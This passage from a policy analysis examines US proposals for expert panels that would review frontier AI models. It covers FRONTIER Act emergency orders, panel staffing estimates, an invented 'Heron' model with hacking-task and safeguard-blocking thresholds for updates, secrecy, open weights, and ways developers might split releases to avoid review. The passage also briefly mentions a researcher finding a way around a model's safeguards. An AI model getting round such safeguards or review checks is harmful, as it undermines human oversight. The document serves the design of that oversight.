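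However, a suspension as short as Fable 5's 18 days could begin and end as a provisional order. Congress would receive a copy within three days, and Commerce would have to publish its reasons for lifting the order, with sensitive parts removed. But nobody would have to prepare a technical assessment, and courts could hear only constitutional challenges. The act therefore requires the least evidence in the first few weeks, when officials know least and an outside opinion would probably help most.

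An outside opinion could also help the secretary judge comparisons with rival models. Anthropic defended Fable 5 by showing that other models could produce the same exploit code. The act excludes risks from information that people can already get elsewhere, but not if the other source is also an AI model. It leaves open how much such a comparison should count, and two secretaries could easily disagree.

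### Where the proposals stand

None of the federal proposals had become law by early December 2026, and bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse. The FRONTIER Act has 11 cosponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is reworking the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal rules, and would add audits of AI systems that help build new models. The reported changes do not include a panel to advise on emergency orders.

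In September, Warner and two other Democrats introduced another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act (PYMNTS, *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*). A Republican objection blocked it in the Senate, but Warner promised to keep pushing for it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

Three other senators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of unsafe models and let companies challenge the decision in court. They had not decided who would run the safety tests (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By the end of September the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

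Democrats will control both houses from January, with at least 259 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats. That is well short of the two-thirds of each house needed to override a presidential veto, and President Trump has resisted measures that might hold back the AI industry, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Some agreement is possible. Cruz, a Republican, told reporters he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk (WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*). Senator Maria Cantwell, who could become chair of the Commerce Committee, wants government and independent experts to test models continuously and auditors to check them before release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

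The proposals have critics on both sides. In June, Obernolte and Trahan published a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). TechCentral reports that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI until the end of June, ruled out "an FDA for AI."

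Hassabis's plan raises the problem of who pays. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares this problem to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. The essay recommends that only money from neutral sources fund the work of defining "safe", while AI companies could help pay for shared testing equipment. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, doubts that a voluntary system would work, because similar international bodies succeeded only when breaking their rules carried real penalties.

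### How many experts would it take?

A panel's workload depends on how many models it reviews, how long each review takes and how many experts work on each review. The average number of reviews open at once equals the average number started per day times the average length of a review in days.

Suppose US developers release nine models in a 30-day month, about as many as in September 2026. The exact count depends on whether smaller and specialized versions of a model count separately. Suppose also that a panel reviews all nine and spends 45 days on each, the longest a provisional order could last under the FRONTIER Act. The panel would then have 9 ÷ 30 × 45 = 13.5 reviews open on average. With five experts on each review, the minimum for China's re-examinations, it would need 68 people, more than the 60 on Europe's scientific panel.

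The table shows how many experts the panel would need at other speeds, if each expert works on one review at a time.

| Models reviewed | 21-day reviews | 30-day reviews | 45-day reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine a month | 32 | 45 | 68 |
| Three a month | 11 | 15 | 23 |
| One in four of the nine | 8 | 12 | 17 |

Reviewing only selected models would reduce the number of experts needed more than shortening each review. Cutting reviews from 45 days to 21 roughly halves the number, while reviewing one model in four reduces it by three-quarters. But shorter reviews can also finish well before a model is replaced. If a developer releases a new version every six or seven weeks, a 45-day review that starts on release day will finish just as the next version appears.

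The panel would need more experts than these averages imply, because releases don't arrive evenly. If it reviews one model in four, takes 45 days over each, and the models arrive at random times, it would have six or fewer reviews open about 94% of the time. Handling six at once would take 30 experts rather than 17. Real releases may bunch together even more, since companies often time their launches to compete with one another.

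Panel members also shouldn't repeat an evaluator's tests. Government staff or auditors can run the tests and write up the results, as NRC staff do for the reactor committee. The panel can then concentrate on whether the results support the proposed decision, which makes a 21-day review more realistic.

### A rule for one model and its updates

No current proposal contains a complete duty to consult on individual models, but such a duty could borrow parts from the other cases. The following example and its numbers are invented. A company wants to release a model called Heron. A government laboratory has tested Heron on 200 secret hacking tasks with its safeguards switched off, and it solved 124.

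The regulator must consult the panel if a model solves at least 20 more tasks than any model the panel has already reviewed. The previous best was 100, so it must consult on Heron. A fixed threshold would be simpler, but it would eventually cover almost every new model as AI improves. The regulator must also consult the panel whenever it plans to restrict a model, or when a developer wants to publish a model's weights, let customers retrain it or connect it to powerful new tools.

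This trigger sends the first model with a new level of ability to the panel and leaves similar models to the staff, much as the FDA does with medical devices. To check the staff's work, the regulator should also send the panel one in ten of the remaining models, chosen at random. A random sample avoids the selection effect, so researchers could compare the panel's advice on ordinary models with the staff's decisions.

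The panel has 21 days to give its opinion. By day 3, it tells the regulator whether the file is complete and whether the regulator has asked the right question. Members write down their judgments before they discuss the case, and the panel's opinion includes those judgments and the vote.

If the panel hasn't answered by day 21, the regulator can decide without it, but must state publicly that the panel missed the deadline and why. Nobody could then mistake the panel's silence for approval, and repeated missed deadlines would show that it needed more people.

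Suppose the panel votes 4–1 to keep Heron's most advanced hacking abilities away from the public, but the regulator wants to allow them for security companies whose identity the developer has checked. The regulator may do so if it answers the panel's technical objections in writing. It would have to respond even if it agreed with the panel, as EPA must with its pesticide panel. If the developer offers a new safeguard after the vote, the panel gets three more days to review it, whereas FDA did not go back to its panel over aducanumab.

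**Updates.** The panel and the regulator also agree in advance which changes need no new review, as the FDA does for some medical software. Heron's developer can release an update on the day it notifies the regulator if the update solves no more than 134 of the hacking tasks, its safeguards block at least 990 of 1,000 dangerous test requests, and users' access and tools stay the same.

| Version | Hacking tasks solved | Dangerous requests blocked | Other change | Result |
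|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron 1.1 | 127 | 993 | Better at translation | Release with a notice |
| Heron 1.2 | 133 | 991 | None | Release with a notice |
| Heron 1.3 | 139 | 995 | None | New review |
| Heron 1.4 | 126 | 994 | Can run unattended for a week | New review |

Heron 1.3 solves only six more tasks than version 1.2, but it needs a new review because the limit stays fixed, as in the defibrillator example. Heron 1.4 is no better at hacking, but it has far more time to do damage before anyone notices.

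The safeguard test needs a limit on repeat attempts. Suppose an update actually blocks only 98.5% of dangerous requests and so should fail. It would still pass by luck about 12% of the time. With ten attempts, each using fresh test requests, it would have about a 72% chance of passing at least once. The rule could allow two attempts and send the update to the panel if it fails both.

An update could also give Heron an ability that nobody thought to test for. According to the Council on Foreign Relations essay, there is no settled way to measure frontier models, and a certificate issued on one day is weak evidence about a system that keeps changing. The evaluators would therefore have to update their tests regularly, and the regulator should be able to reopen a case if users find something unexpected.

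### Acting first and consulting afterwards

Suppose that, two weeks after Heron's release, a researcher reports a way around its safeguards. The regulator can restrict the model at once, but it must give the panel the evidence within 24 hours. The panel gives a preliminary view within 72 hours on whether the method works and whether a narrower restriction would be enough, and a full opinion within 14 days. The restriction expires on day 21 unless the regulator renews it and publishes a response to the panel.

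The panel should advise mainly on what to do next, as ACIP did during the Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause. At least some of the five experts should be new to the case, because those who recommended Heron's release might be slow to accept that its safeguards had failed.

A 21-day limit would sometimes be too short, for example if the developer needed a month to build a new safeguard. The regulator could then renew the restriction, but it would have to show what remained unsafe. Under the FRONTIER Act, the regulator could wait up to 45 days before making a written finding.

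Twenty experts could handle the ordinary reviews under this rule if the trigger and the random sample together picked about one model in four and US developers kept releasing nine a month. The panel would then have four or fewer reviews open about 98% of the time. If conflicts of interest ruled out a third of the members in a typical case, the panel would need about 30. It would also need a few people on call for emergencies, and a serious incident that affected several models at once could still overwhelm it.

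### Secrecy

Experts need to see a hacking test to judge it. Warner's July bill would have the government sponsor every member of its risk board for a top-secret clearance and allow closed meetings on classified information, software vulnerabilities and trade secrets. A panel on individual models could use the same arrangements. According to the Council on Foreign Relations essay, any body with early access to every company's models would become a major target for spies. The panel could reduce the risk of theft by reading files and running tests on the developer's or the government's premises.

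But a clearance requirement gives the government another way to shape the panel. Under Warner's bill, a member who is refused a clearance has to leave the board. An administration that disliked an expert's views might find a security reason to keep that person out. Staggered terms, nominations from outside the department, and a published count of refusals would help.

Closed meetings also remove much of the benefit of consultation, since outsiders can't use advice they never see. The panel could keep the test details secret but publish a short statement on each case that gives the type of danger, the vote, the recommendation and whether the regulator followed it. In August, five Democratic senators asked the administration for a similar unclassified explanation of its own policy, with a classified annex if necessary (MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*).

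### Too few independent experts

Finding thirty people for the panel could be hard, because most of those who know how to test frontier models work for the companies that make them. The FRONTIER Act would require the verification organizations to be independent of the AI industry, so they would be recruiting from the same small group as the panel.

Warner's bill accepts experts from AI companies, which would bring in up-to-date knowledge, but bars them from votes that would directly benefit them or their employers. A vote on one company's model can also help or hurt its rivals, so a strict reading of the rule could bar industry experts from most votes on individual models. It might be better to let them brief the panel and answer its questions, and leave the vote to people without current industry ties. The panel would still need members from other fields, such as people who defend hospital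 or power networks, to make shared errors less likely.

The task may also get harder. Nat Purser, who directs US policy at an institute that supports mandatory audits, told the Associated Press that more powerful models are harder to oversee, partly because it is "getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing." If tests become less reliable, experts will disagree more often and the regulator will learn less from a single vote.

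### Splitting a release

A developer could try to avoid review by launching a modest version of a model, then adding better tools, more time to work on tasks and extra training in separate updates, each too small to require review on its own. It could also sell several specialized models that together do the work of one powerful model.

The bills already contain some defenses against evasion. The FRONTIER Act counts the computing power used in later training as well as the original run, so a developer can't stay below the limit by splitting training into stages. Its emergency orders would normally cover modified versions of a restricted model and new models trained largely on that model's outputs. Warner's bill covers models that someone could modify to become dangerous, as well as systems that combine several models.

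However, the FRONTIER Act has its own gap, because the under secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models will fall outside the act until Congress changes it. A trigger based on test results would cover them, but only if someone tested them.

The act also leaves the under secretary to define which changes to a model are substantial. In the meantime, developers would presumably rely on their own judgment, much as reactor owners do when they change a plant. An inspector could check a sample of the updates classed as minor. A developer that had misclassified one could lose, for a year, the right to release updates without review.

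### Open weights

All of these rules assume that somebody can withdraw a model. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy and run the model, so a later restriction can stop new downloads from the developer but can't recall existing copies. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would bind the developer and anyone who knowingly helped it break the order, but it wouldn't affect copies that other people already have.

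The panel therefore has to advise before weights are released, and silence on day 21 should not count as permission. The regulator could extend the deadline once, perhaps to 45 days, so that an overloaded panel couldn't block a release forever. Meanwhile, the developer could offer the model over the internet if the regulator didn't object. The FRONTIER Act already treats the release of weights as an example of a substantial modification, although it would require only a published report, not an expert review.

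This does not address models from other countries. Chinese developers such as Zhipu, whose founder argues that broad access makes AI more secure, publish their models' weights and have no reason to wait for an American panel. A strict US rule might even increase their market share. The five senators warned that unpredictable restrictions encourage companies to switch to Chinese models, though a rule with fixed deadlines and published reasons should worry those companies less than a sudden order.

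If a dangerous foreign model appeared, the panel could still advise the government on defense. It could quickly test which software flaws the model finds most easily, and recommend which hospitals, utilities and software companies to warn first.
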